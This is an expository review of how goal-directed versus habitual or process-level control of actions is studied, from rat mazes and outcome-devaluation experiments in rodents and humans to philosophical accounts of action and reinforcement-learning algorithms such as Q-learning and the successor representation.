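# Goals and processes: how animals, people and AI systems represent what an action is for and how it is done

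## One action, two descriptions

People can describe almost any action in two ways. Someone walking to a shop is getting milk, and is also putting one foot in front of the other along a particular street. A *goal-level description* identifies an action by the outcome it aims at, whatever movements produce it. A *process-level description* identifies an action by its movements or sequence of steps, whatever outcome they produce. Both can be true of the same walk, but it is harder to tell which, if either, matches something inside the walker that guides the walking. Psychologists began testing this in animals in the first half of the twentieth century, and researchers now study the same problem in infants, apes and artificial neural networks.

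### The cross-shaped maze

The best-known test uses a cross-shaped maze. A rat starts in the south arm, runs to the centre, turns right and finds food at the end of the east arm. After enough runs it makes no mistakes. It may have learned where the food is, or it may have learned to turn right at the centre. Either would explain its behaviour, because from the south a right turn leads east. So the experimenter starts the rat from the north arm, where a right turn leads west. Psychologists say the rat has learned a place if it now goes east, and a response if it turns right.

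The maze came out of a dispute that *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) traces back to the 1930s. Clark Hull explained learned behaviour by links between a stimulus and a response, which grow stronger each time the response is rewarded. Edward Tolman thought animals learn how things in their surroundings are related and use this "cognitive map" to reach what they want.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) compared how fast two groups of rats learned. They started both groups sometimes from one arm and sometimes from the opposite arm during training, rather than switching the starting arm as a final test. For the place group, the food stayed in one arm, so the correct turn depended on the start. For the response group, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. Whyte (2009) reports in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* that all the place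 rats reached the criterion of ten faultless runs in a row, but only three of the eight response rats did so within 72 trials. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that heading for the goal comes more naturally to a rat than making a fixed turn.

Other laboratories soon got the opposite result. Blodgett and McCutchan (1948) trained rats from a single start in a plain room with one landmark, a reflective disc, and then moved the disc to the other side. Most of the rats kept making the same turn. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle argued that rats use whatever cues the situation offers and are not by nature either place learners or response learners. According to Goodman, surroundings full of visible objects favour place learning, while bare surroundings and stress favour response learning.

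The amount of practice also matters. Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats to run from one start arm to one food arm, then tested them from the opposite arm on day 8, after 28 runs, and on day 16, after 28 more. Before each test they injected either salt solution or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly silences neurons. The injection went into the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, or into the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum that supports links between stimulus and response. Most rats that received salt solution went to the old food place on day 8 and made the old turn on day 16. On day 8, silencing the hippocampus abolished the preference for the place, and silencing the caudate nucleus made no difference. On day 16, silencing the hippocampus made no difference, but rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went back to choosing the place.

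So after two weeks the rats still knew the place, but the learned turn now controlled their behavior. *Place versus response learning revisited* also found that well-trained rats showed strong place learning and strong response learning at the same time, in experiments on a maze with radiating arms. An agent may represent both the goal and the movement, and the question is then which one controls its behavior at a given moment. Control can shift early in training. In an experiment by Chang and Gold (2003) that Whyte describes, five of six rats chose the place after 20 training trials, but the trend had reversed by the test at 40.

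In 1949, Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews pointed out that a rat which goes east from both starts may have learned a compass direction rather than a place. Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008), in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*, tested this in a round pool where rats learn to swim to a hidden platform. For the tests, they removed the platform and shifted the whole pool by 75 centimetres, so that the platform's old position in the room lay in the opposite quarter of the pool. In four tests spread over 240 training trials, all eight rats with a shifted pool swam first in the trained direction, to the wrong spot in the room. Rats showed a modest preference for the correct spot only when the experimenters filled the pool to the brim, which nearly eliminated its wall as a cue. A compass direction is neither a turn nor an outcome, so the cross maze supports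 a narrower conclusion than the textbook one, namely that a rat that goes east from the north has learned something more than "turn right".

The rat ultimately wants the food, not the east arm. A separate test, outcome devaluation, shows whether it would still run if the food became worthless.

### Three meanings of "process"

The word "process" covers three things in this literature. It can mean the *movements*, such as swinging the body ninety degrees to the right. It can mean the *sequence of steps*, such as leaving the start arm, going to the centre and taking the east arm. A rat can carry out the same steps with different movements, by running or, if the maze is flooded, by swimming. "Process" can also mean the internal operations that select the action, called *computation* in this report.

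Much confusion comes from mixing up computations with steps. The course notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, for instance, follow the psychologist Anthony Dickinson in describing a "goal-directed process" and a "habitual process" that both control behaviour. These are computations, and both can produce the same right turn. The goal-directed process uses what the animal expects its action to cause and what that outcome is worth to it now, while the habitual process triggers a response that past reward has attached to a situation.

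"Goal" is also ambiguous. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2016), in *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription*, point out that it can mean the outcome of an action or a mental state that directs the agent towards that outcome. They use the word for the outcome, which is better because it lets us ask whether an agent represents its goal at all. A *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something and that the agent uses to guide its behaviour.

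### Many descriptions, linked by "in order to"

An action can have more than two descriptions. In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) imagined a man who pumps poisoned water into the supply of a house. She argued that he performs one action with several descriptions, which "in order to" connects. He moves his arm up and down in order to work the pump, works the pump in order to fill the tank, and fills the tank in order to poison the people who live there.

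"Goal" and "process" are therefore relative terms. Filling the tank is the outcome of the arm movements but a step toward the poisoning. A claim that an agent "represents the goal" is not very informative unless it specifies which link in the chain is meant. An experiment that separates the arm movement from the filling of the tank does not show whether the agent represents any later outcome.

Many true descriptions of an action fall outside the chain. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) gives the example of a person who is typing a handout and whose next few keystrokes will crash the computer. "Typing", "preparing a handout" and "making the computer crash" all truly describe what the person is doing, but only the first two describe it as intentional. Anscombe's test is to ask "Why are you doing that?" in the sense that calls for a reason. If the typist is asked this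 about the crash and answers "I didn't know I was", the question does not apply to it.

The test has limits. Speaks objects that people who deceive themselves can be wrong about why they act, and a rat cannot answer at all. Anscombe's chain sets out an order among descriptions, and she denied that it reports what goes on in the agent's mind at the time. The man at the pump may have planned every link that morning but be thinking about lunch as he pumps. Finding out which links an agent represents while it acts requires a different kind of evidence.

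### A useful description and a claim about the inside

Goal-level descriptions are often useful even for systems that everyone assumes are simple inside. Tugby (2024) lists heat-seeking missiles, speed governors and thermostats among the machines that people describe in terms of goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes it treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. This works well for chess programs, whose moves are far easier to predict from "it wants to protect its queen" than from the code. Dennett also held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail in this way.

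Even if the stance is useful, we may still want to know about the mechanism. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* separates the two questions with a comparison from computer science. A nondeterministic automaton is an abstract machine that may have several possible next steps at a given point, while a deterministic one always has exactly one. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that gives the same output for every input, though the equivalent is usually much larger. Calling a machine "nondeterministic" can therefore mean either that this is the simpler way to summarise its behaviour or that it is actually built that way. Likewise, "goal-directed" can summarise a system's behaviour or describe its internal mechanism. Dickinson's definition of a goal-directed action is mechanistic, because it requires the animal to represent both the link from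 action to outcome and the outcome's current value.

During training in the cross maze, "it is going for the food in the east" and "it turns right at the centre" predict every run equally well, so an observer can use whichever is more convenient. When the animal starts from the north arm, the two descriptions predict different things, so at least one must be wrong.

### How the tests work

Most experiments in this field separate a movement from an outcome that training or everyday life has linked to it. Some keep the outcome fixed and change the movement needed to reach it, as happened to Tolman's place group throughout training and happens to any rat started from the north with the food still in the east. Others keep the movement fixed and change its outcome or the value of that outcome. If behaviour follows the outcome, the agent was relying on something at the goal level. If the old movement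 persists, the agent was not doing so, at least at that moment.

The design can fail to separate possibilities that the experimenter hasn't thought of. Tolman's group separated turns from places but not directions from places, a flaw that a second team noticed.

### States, actions, rewards, policies and values

Much of the later work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. *Prioritized Sweeping Neural DynaQ with Multiple Predecessors, and Hippocampal Replays* (2018) simulates rats in a T-shaped maze made up of 32 squares, each representing an area of ten centimetres by ten. The actions are moving north, south, east and west. The state combines the rat's position with a memory of recent rewards, which the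 rat needs because the rewarded side can change.

A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action, say 1 for reaching the food and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of an action in a state is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

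Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the state, a the action, E the average over possible outcomes, r₁ the reward after the first step, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the food lies three steps east of the centre and γ is 0.9, going east from the centre has the value 0.9² = 0.81. Going west into an empty arm where the trial ends has the value 0. The value 0.81 represents how much discounted reward the agent can expect, but not that the reward is food.

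In a simulated cross-maze, the programmer's choice of actions can determine, before any learning starts, whether the rat behaves like a place learner. If the centre is a single state and the actions are compass directions, a rat that has learned to go east at the centre when starting from the south will also go east when starting from the north. If the actions are "left", "right" and "straight on" instead, the same learning rule produces a rat that turns right from the north as well and ends up in the west.

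### Reading activity and changing it

Researchers can look inside a system as well as observe its behaviour. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights do not change after training ends. The network's *activity* is the set of numbers that its units produce for a particular input. It changes with the input, much as the firing of a rat's neurons changes as the rat moves.

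A *probe* is a small model trained to read information from that activity. Researchers might record the activity of a maze-running network on thousands of trials, note which arm held the food each time, and fit a weighted sum of the unit activities that predicts that arm. If the probe also succeeds on new trials, the activity carries information about where the food is.

That covers only half of the definition of a representation, because the network may carry the information without using it. A network that has only learned to turn right still receives a view of the maze, and a probe may recover the food's location from traces of that view that don't affect the network's choice. A powerful probe may even compute the location from information that the network never combines.

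An *intervention* addresses the other half. The researcher leaves the input alone, changes the activity from the pattern that means "food in the east" to the one that means "food in the west", and sees whether the agent now goes west. A specific change predicted in advance is much better evidence than a general decline, because damage almost anywhere can make an agent perform worse. The lidocaine result of day 16 is so informative because the rats, with the caudate nucleus silenced, switched to the other sensible choice instead of blundering about.

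Interventions can also mislead, mostly when they seem to show that a part is indispensable. In *Evidence of allocentric spatial learning in male rats with large lesions*, rats with extensive damage to the hippocampus took longer routes to a hidden platform than intact rats. Yet their routes grew shorter with practice, and the change from trial to trial did not differ significantly between the groups. The hippocampus evidently helps a rat find a place, but other parts of the brain can do some of that work without it.

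## Testing whether an action depends on its outcome

The cross maze tests whether a rat has learned a turn or a place, but it doesn't change the value of the food. A rat that runs east may do so because it expects food there and wants it, or because past rewards have made running east a habit. *Outcome devaluation* can distinguish these explanations by making the food worthless to the animal after training.

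### Train, devalue, test

Most devaluation experiments use a lever instead of a maze. A hungry rat first learns to press the lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick, or by letting it eat pellets until it is full. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts how often the rat presses it, but pressing produces no food. Psychologists call this last stage an *extinction test*.

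The rat has to learn that the pellets are bad while the lever is out of reach. If it became sick just after pressing, it might press less simply because the sickness had punished pressing, even if it knew nothing about the pellets. The test also has to take place without pellets, because a rat that pressed and received a disgusting pellet would learn on the spot to stop. A rat that presses less under these conditions must be combining two things it learned at different times: that the lever produces these pellets, and that the pellets are now unpleasant.

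Pressing declines in any extinction test, though, and a rat that has recently been sick may be less active. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, dealt with both problems by giving hungry rats two foods. The rats earned one by pressing and received the other whatever they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the other group to the free food. In the extinction test, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the other group. This happened whether the two foods came on separate days or alternated within each session. They also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong, since a weaker aversion to the free food could have produced the same difference.

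The result was hard to explain with the kind of theory Clark Hull had defended. If a reward only strengthens the link between seeing the lever and pressing it, the link contains no information about the food, so a later change in the food's value cannot affect it.

### Knowing what the lever does

For an action to be goal-directed by Dickinson's definition, the animal must know that the action causes the outcome and must currently want the outcome. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain how devaluation tests both criteria. Changing the food's value can directly alter pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces the food and takes into account the food's current value to it. If devaluation doesn't change a rat's pressing, the rat could be failing to meet either criterion.

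*Contingency degradation* tests the knowledge of cause and effect by itself. The contingency between an action and an outcome is the difference that the action makes to the outcome's probability:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose food arrives in 10% of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.1. The experimenter then starts delivering free food in 10% of the seconds without a press, and ΔP falls to 0. The food is as attractive as before and follows a press just as often, so a simple link between lever and pressing should persist. But a rat that has learned that pressing causes food should press less, because pressing no longer makes food more likely. Free food may also reduce pressing by filling the rat up, so the experiment needs a comparison, such as a second lever with a different food that still depends on pressing.

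### When training produces habits

Adams (1982) found that rats given more extended training kept pressing after the food had been devalued, as Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) recount in *Motivational control of habits*. Their pressing had become a *habit*, triggered by the situation regardless of the food's current value.

The amount of training may matter less than what the animal experiences during it. In 1985 Dickinson argued that a response becomes independent of its outcome when the animal no longer experiences how changes in its behaviour change what it gets. A well-trained rat presses a lever at a steady, high rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less.

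The rule for delivering food can also favour habits early in training. On a *ratio schedule*, every press has the same chance of producing food, so a rat that presses six times as fast gets six times as much. On an *interval schedule*, food becomes available after a varying delay, and the next press collects it. If the delay averages 30 seconds, a rat that presses once every six seconds gets about 1.8 pellets a minute, and a rat that presses every second gets about 2.0. Pressing faster makes almost no difference, and Dickinson reported that even limited training with such a weak connection between effort and reward favours habits.

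Ratio schedules can keep an action goal-directed for a long time. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats earned alcohol for about one press in three. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less right after drinking alcohol than right after drinking sugar solution, although the effect had grown in some rats and shrunk in others.

A conspicuous cue seems to have the opposite effect. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats were trained with a lever that slid into the box at the start of each trial. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but no longer were when tested after six. Some learning in rats is insensitive to devaluation from the start, according to *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*. Insensitivity is therefore not always the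 result of a slow shift away from goal-directed control.

### Removing one kind of control

Damage to different parts of the brain can make rats' actions more goal-directed or more habitual. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* summarises two results from Killcross and Coutureau. After both short and long training, rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a region near the front of the brain, ignored devaluation, while damage to the nearby infralimbic cortex made rats more sensitive to it.

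Neuroscientists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. It is more informative than the effect of damaging a single region, because a general loss of ability, such as poorer memory, would not make rats less sensitive to devaluation in one case and more sensitive in the other.

The dorsal striatum has a similar division. It includes the caudate nucleus, which Packard and McGaugh silenced in the cross maze. According to *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, called the dorsolateral striatum, remain goal-directed even after extended training. Damage to the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, makes habits appear early. Rats with damage towards the back of the dorsomedial striatum also ignore contingency degradation, so both of Dickinson's criteria appear to depend on that region.

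Permanently damaging a rat's dorsolateral striatum before training doesn't reveal whether the rat needs the region to form a habit or only to express it. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, separated these possibilities by silencing the region only during the tests. They trained mice, with their heads held still, to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Keeping the head still will let future experiments follow the same neurons as a habit forms. Every mouse eventually worked on an interval schedule with an average delay of 30 seconds, some for two days and others for seven.

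Before each devaluation test, the mice had 45 minutes of unlimited access to one flavour. This was the flavour they had earned by pressing on one test day and the alternative on the other, so they were about equally full both times. They then had ten minutes with the lever but no drink. The mice with two days of training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other. The mice with seven days of training pressed about as much on both test days.

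In a further *omission test*, the drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but each lever press restarted the wait. Mice got the most drinks by not pressing, but the overtrained mice kept pressing and received fewer than the briefly trained ones.

To silence the dorsolateral striatum, the team used a virus to give its neurons an artificial receptor that quietens them in the presence of a particular drug. Control mice received the drug but lacked the receptor. In tests on 39 mice, the overtrained controls again ignored both the devaluation and the omission rule. Overtrained mice with a silenced dorsolateral striatum responded to both, much as briefly trained mice did. They had no new chance to learn what the lever produced before the devaluation test, so they must have retained that knowledge through overtraining. However, that knowledge did not control their pressing while the dorsolateral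 striatum was active.

### Overtraining people

Researchers have had much more trouble showing that practice turns human actions into habits. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) adapted the lever experiment for people lying in a brain scanner. One key earned M&Ms while one abstract pattern was on the screen, and a different key earned corn chips while another pattern was showing. Both keys delivered food on an interval schedule with an average delay of ten seconds. One group of 16 people practised for two eight-minute sessions on a single day. Another 16 practised for four sessions a day on three days, six times as much in total.

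Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the task for three minutes without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, but the three-day group (15 people, after excluding one outlier) kept pressing for it. Both groups' liking for the eaten snack had fallen by similar amounts, so the extra practice seemed to have produced a habit.

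Nine years later, de Wit and her colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through longer training. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either two or 33 practice trials for each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The students with more practice were no more likely than the others to keep pressing a pedal when warned of a shock to that wrist.

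Two of the other attempts closely copied the snack experiment, but outside the scanner, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In Amsterdam, the three-day group pressed an average of 11,407 times during training and the one-day group 2,105 times. In both cities, both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, and the length of training did not affect the size of this drop. In each experiment, the data favoured, by nearly four to one, a model in which training length had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation.

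A small difference in procedure may have contributed to the conflicting results. Participants in New York and Amsterdam were told at the start of every day that they did not have to keep pressing if they wanted no more snacks. Participants in the original experiment read this instruction only on the first day. The one-day group had therefore read it shortly before the test, while the three-day group had read it two days earlier, so forgetting the instruction could have been mistaken for an effect of practice. de Wit and colleagues raise this possibility but suspect that the difference was minor.

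Tricomi later joined Pool, Gera and colleagues to repeat the experiment in four laboratories, with more than 300 people and a preregistered analysis plan. *Determining the effects of training duration* (2022) reports that no laboratory found a significant effect of training length. When the team combined its results with the earlier ones, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a difference that chance could easily explain.

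These repetitions all took place outside a scanner, and the stress of being scanned might encourage habits. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) note that Gera and colleagues (2023) put participants back into the scanner to test this and found almost the same result as the four laboratories.

### Too little time to overrule a habit

People may still form habits that these experiments cannot detect, because someone with time to think can notice an urge to press the old key and overrule it. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) therefore used a *forced-response task*, which controls how long people have to prepare each response.

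Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned the correct responses to four stimuli, either in a single session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. People with four days of practice made the old response more often than people with one session, but only when they had very little time to respond after seeing the stimulus.

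The forced-response task changes which movement is correct but not the value of the outcome, so it is not a devaluation test. It shows that practice ties a movement to a stimulus, and that people can usually suppress the movement given enough time. Luque and colleagues tested more directly whether an action depends on its outcome, by devaluing outcomes and having people respond under time pressure. Participants took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value than when it had kept it. This slowing increased with training and did not appear without time pressure.

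A short deadline does not always make people respond out of habit. In Amsterdam, de Wit's team followed the main test with a rapid one that showed each pattern for only 0.8 seconds. People were told to respond only for the snack they now preferred. Over 27 presentations of each pattern, they pressed about 22 times for the preferred snack and fewer than three times for the other. Three days of practice did not change this result.

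People may still be able to overrule a habit within 0.8 seconds. In the rapid test, they also only had to hold back a response, whereas in the forced-response task they had to choose a different one. Du and Haith (2025) found that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more readily than starting it, which could explain why practice had an effect in only one of the tasks.

### The people who keep pressing

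The averages in the snack experiments hid large differences between people. Pool and her colleagues calculated how much more each participant's pressing fell for the devalued snack than for the other snack. The scores formed two clusters. Most people in both training groups scored close to zero, and the average effect came from a minority with high scores. Gera and colleagues found the same split.

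Both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day. If 16 minutes of practice already makes most people habitual, three days can add little, so comparing the groups will show no effect of training. In an unplanned analysis, Pool and colleagues also found that people with high anxiety and worry were habitual after one day, while calmer people became habitual only with more practice. Vázquez-Millán's team later looked for this pattern and did not find it.

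Many of those who kept pressing may have wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat what they earned during the test, so a person who was full could still collect M&Ms for later. Participants may also have thought the experimenters wanted a high score, or pressed because there was nothing else to do. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or impatience. These people would all look habitual in the test while acting for an outcome they valued.

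Other experiments suggest that such motives matter. In a study that Eder and colleagues describe, a cue for lemonade made people work harder to get it. The experimenters then made the lemonade taste bad. The cue lost its effect when participants expected to drink the lemonade straight after the test, but not when they expected to drink it only later. Smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted likewise kept responding to cues for tobacco, and they knew that they would want cigarettes again.

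Vázquez-Millán and his colleagues tried to remove these motives, such as a full person's wish to save a snack for later, by replacing food with money. Pressing earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same and could bring a participant up to 15 euros. After two blocks of training on one day or twelve blocks over three days, participants learned from a message that acquiring one of the two would now reduce their money, so they had no reason to save it up.

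The team excluded 16 of the 123 students because they could not correctly say which pattern led to which reward. Among the remaining 107, the length of training again had no significant effect on sensitivity to devaluation. The researchers had predicted a single cluster of goal-directed people but found two. But this time the larger cluster, with 71 people, was the one that adjusted strongly, and most of the other 36 also adjusted to some degree.

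The strongly adjusting cluster included 31 of the 55 briefly trained students (56%) and 40 of the 52 overtrained ones (77%). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits reach full strength on the first day, which doesn't explain why further practice would make people more flexible. Vázquez-Millán's team suggests that the overtrained students knew the task better and so were less likely to misunderstand the announcement.

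The team also reanalysed the data from both earlier studies and found that people whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen less, relative to the other snack, tended to change their pressing less. The rank correlations were 0.20 in the data of Pool and colleagues and 0.28 in those of Gera and colleagues, and the money experiment gave a similar correlation of 0.32. Changes in hunger did not predict changes in pressing, so a person could evidently be much less hungry and still find the snack worth having.

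The scoring method was also flawed. Some students in the money experiment never pressed for the devalued reward during the test but were still put in the "insensitive" cluster, because they had pressed so rarely during training that stopping altogether counted as a small change.

These results make failed devaluation a good explanation for part of the persistence, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. The money experiment also changed two things at once, using money instead of food and an announcement instead of a meal. It had no comparison group that went through the old procedure, and an announcement may itself prompt people to think about their goals. Vázquez-Millán and his colleagues reply that the tasks of Hardwick and Luque also used explicit instructions and still revealed habits. Those tasks put people under time pressure, however. Without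 that pressure, the money experiment cannot show whether the students had formed habits and overruled them.

### What a failed devaluation test can show

If an animal or person works less for an outcome after it has been devalued, and the controls are sound, the outcome's current value must have influenced the action. A habit may still have formed but been overridden by a more deliberate choice. If the action persists, more explanations are possible, and habit is only one of them.

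The agent may still want the outcome, or it may want something else that the same action brings. In Anscombe's terms, the experimenter has made one link in the chain worthless, but the agent may be acting for the sake of a different one. A student who presses to earn M&Ms should stop when full, but one who presses to do well in the experiment has no reason to stop. Both students are pursuing a goal, but the test was designed to detect only the first student's.

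An agent may also persist because it never learned, or cannot recall, which action produces which outcome. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation, and researchers have interpreted this as a sign of unusually strong habits. Weak goal-directed control would produce the same behaviour. De Wit and her colleagues lean towards this second explanation because longer practice did not increase persistence in their own experiments.

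Brain activity can provide some independent evidence that a person anticipates the outcome. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025) taught 59 people which of two keys to press for each of eight shapes. A correct press produced a casino chip showing a house or a face, followed by money. In some blocks one kind of chip was counterfeit and paid nothing, so the best choice was then to press the other key.

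Before a chip appeared, activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, carried information about which chip was coming. People whose activity in part of this region differed more clearly between chips also adjusted better to the counterfeits. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and because it is a correlation, it does not establish that the activity guided the choices.

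Even when persistence really is a habit, the habit may be confined to one action. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions*, mice with extended training kept pressing a lever after the reward had lost its value. Their licking and their checks of the place where the reward arrived remained sensitive to the change, so the mice had evidently registered the loss of value.

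## Computations that can produce the same action

A devaluation test can show that an action depends on the current value of its outcome, but not how the agent takes that value into account. Reinforcement learning offers several methods for doing so, and an agent using one of them passes the test without planning ahead.

### One lever and four algorithms

A hypothetical box has a lever, a chain and two hatches. When a rat presses the lever, the left hatch opens, and one step later a pellet worth 10 to the rat appears there. When it pulls the chain, the right hatch opens and nothing appears. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and pulling is worth 0.

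*Model-free control* stores the number 9. The rat learns it from *prediction errors*, which are differences between what it expected and what it got. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the rule of the standard algorithm, Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, r the reward just received, s′ the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) the highest value stored for any action in that state. Suppose η is 0.5 and every value starts at 0. The first press changes no values, because the value of waiting at the open hatch is still 0. The pellet then raises the value of waiting at the left hatch to 5. The second press leads to a state whose highest value is 5, so the value of pressing rises by half of 0.9 × 5, to 2.25. After the third press it is 4.5, and with practice it approaches 9, but it contains no information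 about hatches or pellets.

*Model-based control* stores what each event leads to and how much each outcome is worth. To choose, the rat works forwards from the action. Pressing the lever opens the left hatch, which brings a pellet worth 10, so pressing is worth 9.

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often the rat can expect to find itself in each future state, with later visits counting for less. For pressing, the entry for "left hatch open" is 1 and the entry for "pellet" is 0.9. To choose, the rat multiplies each entry M by the current worth R of that state and adds the results:

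Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

This takes one round of multiplication, however many steps away the food is. However, the rat no longer knows the separate steps. Its record for the lever includes a pellet but not the fact that the pellet comes via the left hatch.

The fourth algorithm stores only a *habit strength*, H, which grows a little each time the rat presses:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

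If α is 0.1, H is 0.1 after one press, 0.65 after ten and 0.995 after fifty. The formula does not include the pellet, so H would have grown just as fast if the rat had received no pellets. Something other than H has to get the rat to start pressing.

### Changing the pellet and changing the route

Now the experimenter makes the pellets worthless while the lever is out of reach. The model-based rat works forwards again, arrives at a pellet worth 0 and stops pressing. The rat with a successor representation multiplies 0.9 by 0 and stops too. The stored value of 9 and the habit strength of 0.995 do not change, so rats that rely on either keep pressing.

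Another test changes where the pellets appear but not their value. The experimenter removes the lever and the chain and opens the hatches by hand, and the rat sees that pellets now appear on the right and never on the left. When the lever and chain return, the model-based rat combines this with its knowledge that the chain opens the right hatch, so it now values pulling at 9 and pressing at 0. The rat with a successor representation still has an entry of 0.9 for a pellet after pressing, and it cannot correct that entry until it presses and sees what follows.

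| What the rat uses | After training | Pellet becomes worthless | Pellet moves to the right hatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free value | 9: presses | 9: presses | 9: presses |
| Model-based calculation | 9: presses | 0: stops | 0: pulls the chain |
| Successor representation | 9: presses | 0: stops | 9: presses |
| Habit strength | 0.995: presses | 0.995: presses | 0.995: presses |

A devaluation test therefore cannot distinguish model-based control from a successor representation. Neither test can distinguish a stored value from a habit strength, but further pressing would, because repeated unrewarded presses lower the stored value and raise the habit strength, H.

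### Looking for the successor representation in people

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested people with both kinds of change. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second picture onwards, with the two rewards swapped in some games and the third pictures swapped in others. Either way, the first picture that used to lead to the larger reward now led to the smaller one. Finally, participants said which first picture they preferred.

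Researchers had traditionally taken success with either change as a sign of model-based learning. A purely model-based learner should adapt equally well to both changes, while a purely model-free learner should adapt to neither. The 58 participants changed their preferences more after the rewards had swapped than after the pictures had, and they took longer to answer after the pictures had swapped. But their preferences still shifted far more after the picture swap than in control games where nothing changed, which would not have happened with a successor representation alone.

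People might simply learn new rewards faster than new sequences. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner that does this, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions between states. Momennejad's team had addressed this possibility in a second experiment, in which 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a large reward appeared in a room that people could already reach but had learned to avoid. They had to learn only about the reward, but it changed the best choice in a middle room and therefore the best choice at the start. A planner that learns rewards quickly should adapt easily, but a successor representation should fail because its stored expectations assume that the person will keep making the old choice in the middle room.

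People switched their first choice less often in this condition than when existing rewards changed, and about as often as when the transitions changed. This is good evidence against the planner with two learning speeds. The best-fitting model combined a successor representation with model-based calculation. This combination only roughly approximates what people do, since they might also rehearse the changed sequence between trials and so update their stored expectations.

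### When each controller should take over

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) uses the errors that each method makes to explain why a brain would rely on stored values even if planning adapts better. A planner can use a new fact immediately in any choice it affects. A stored value adjusts only after repeated experience, because new information about the food has to pass back through each earlier step, as in the Q-learning example. But planning takes time and memory, and every extra step can add an error, whereas looking up a stored value adds almost none.

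They proposed that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain, where uncertainty means not knowing the true odds. A rat that is sure a lever produces a reward half the time is not uncertain in this sense, although it can't predict whether the next press will produce one.

In their simulations, the two controllers' estimates started out equally uncertain, and the planner's were more certain early in training. Neither controller's estimates ever became fully certain, because both gave old experience less weight in case the task had changed. After long training, the other controller's stored value was more certain than the planner's estimate for pressing a lever, which was two actions away from the food. For the last action, going to the food tray, the planner needed one step fewer and its estimate remained more certain. The planner's estimate also remained more certain for the lever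 when there were two actions and two foods, because the same amount of experience then had to cover more possibilities.

Rats show much the same pattern. Overtrained rats often keep pressing a lever for devalued food if it is the only action they have learned, but not if they have learned two actions for two foods. Their visits to the food tray seem to remain sensitive to devaluation, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one experiment, the difference was significant only when the researchers combined data from intact rats and two groups with brain damage.

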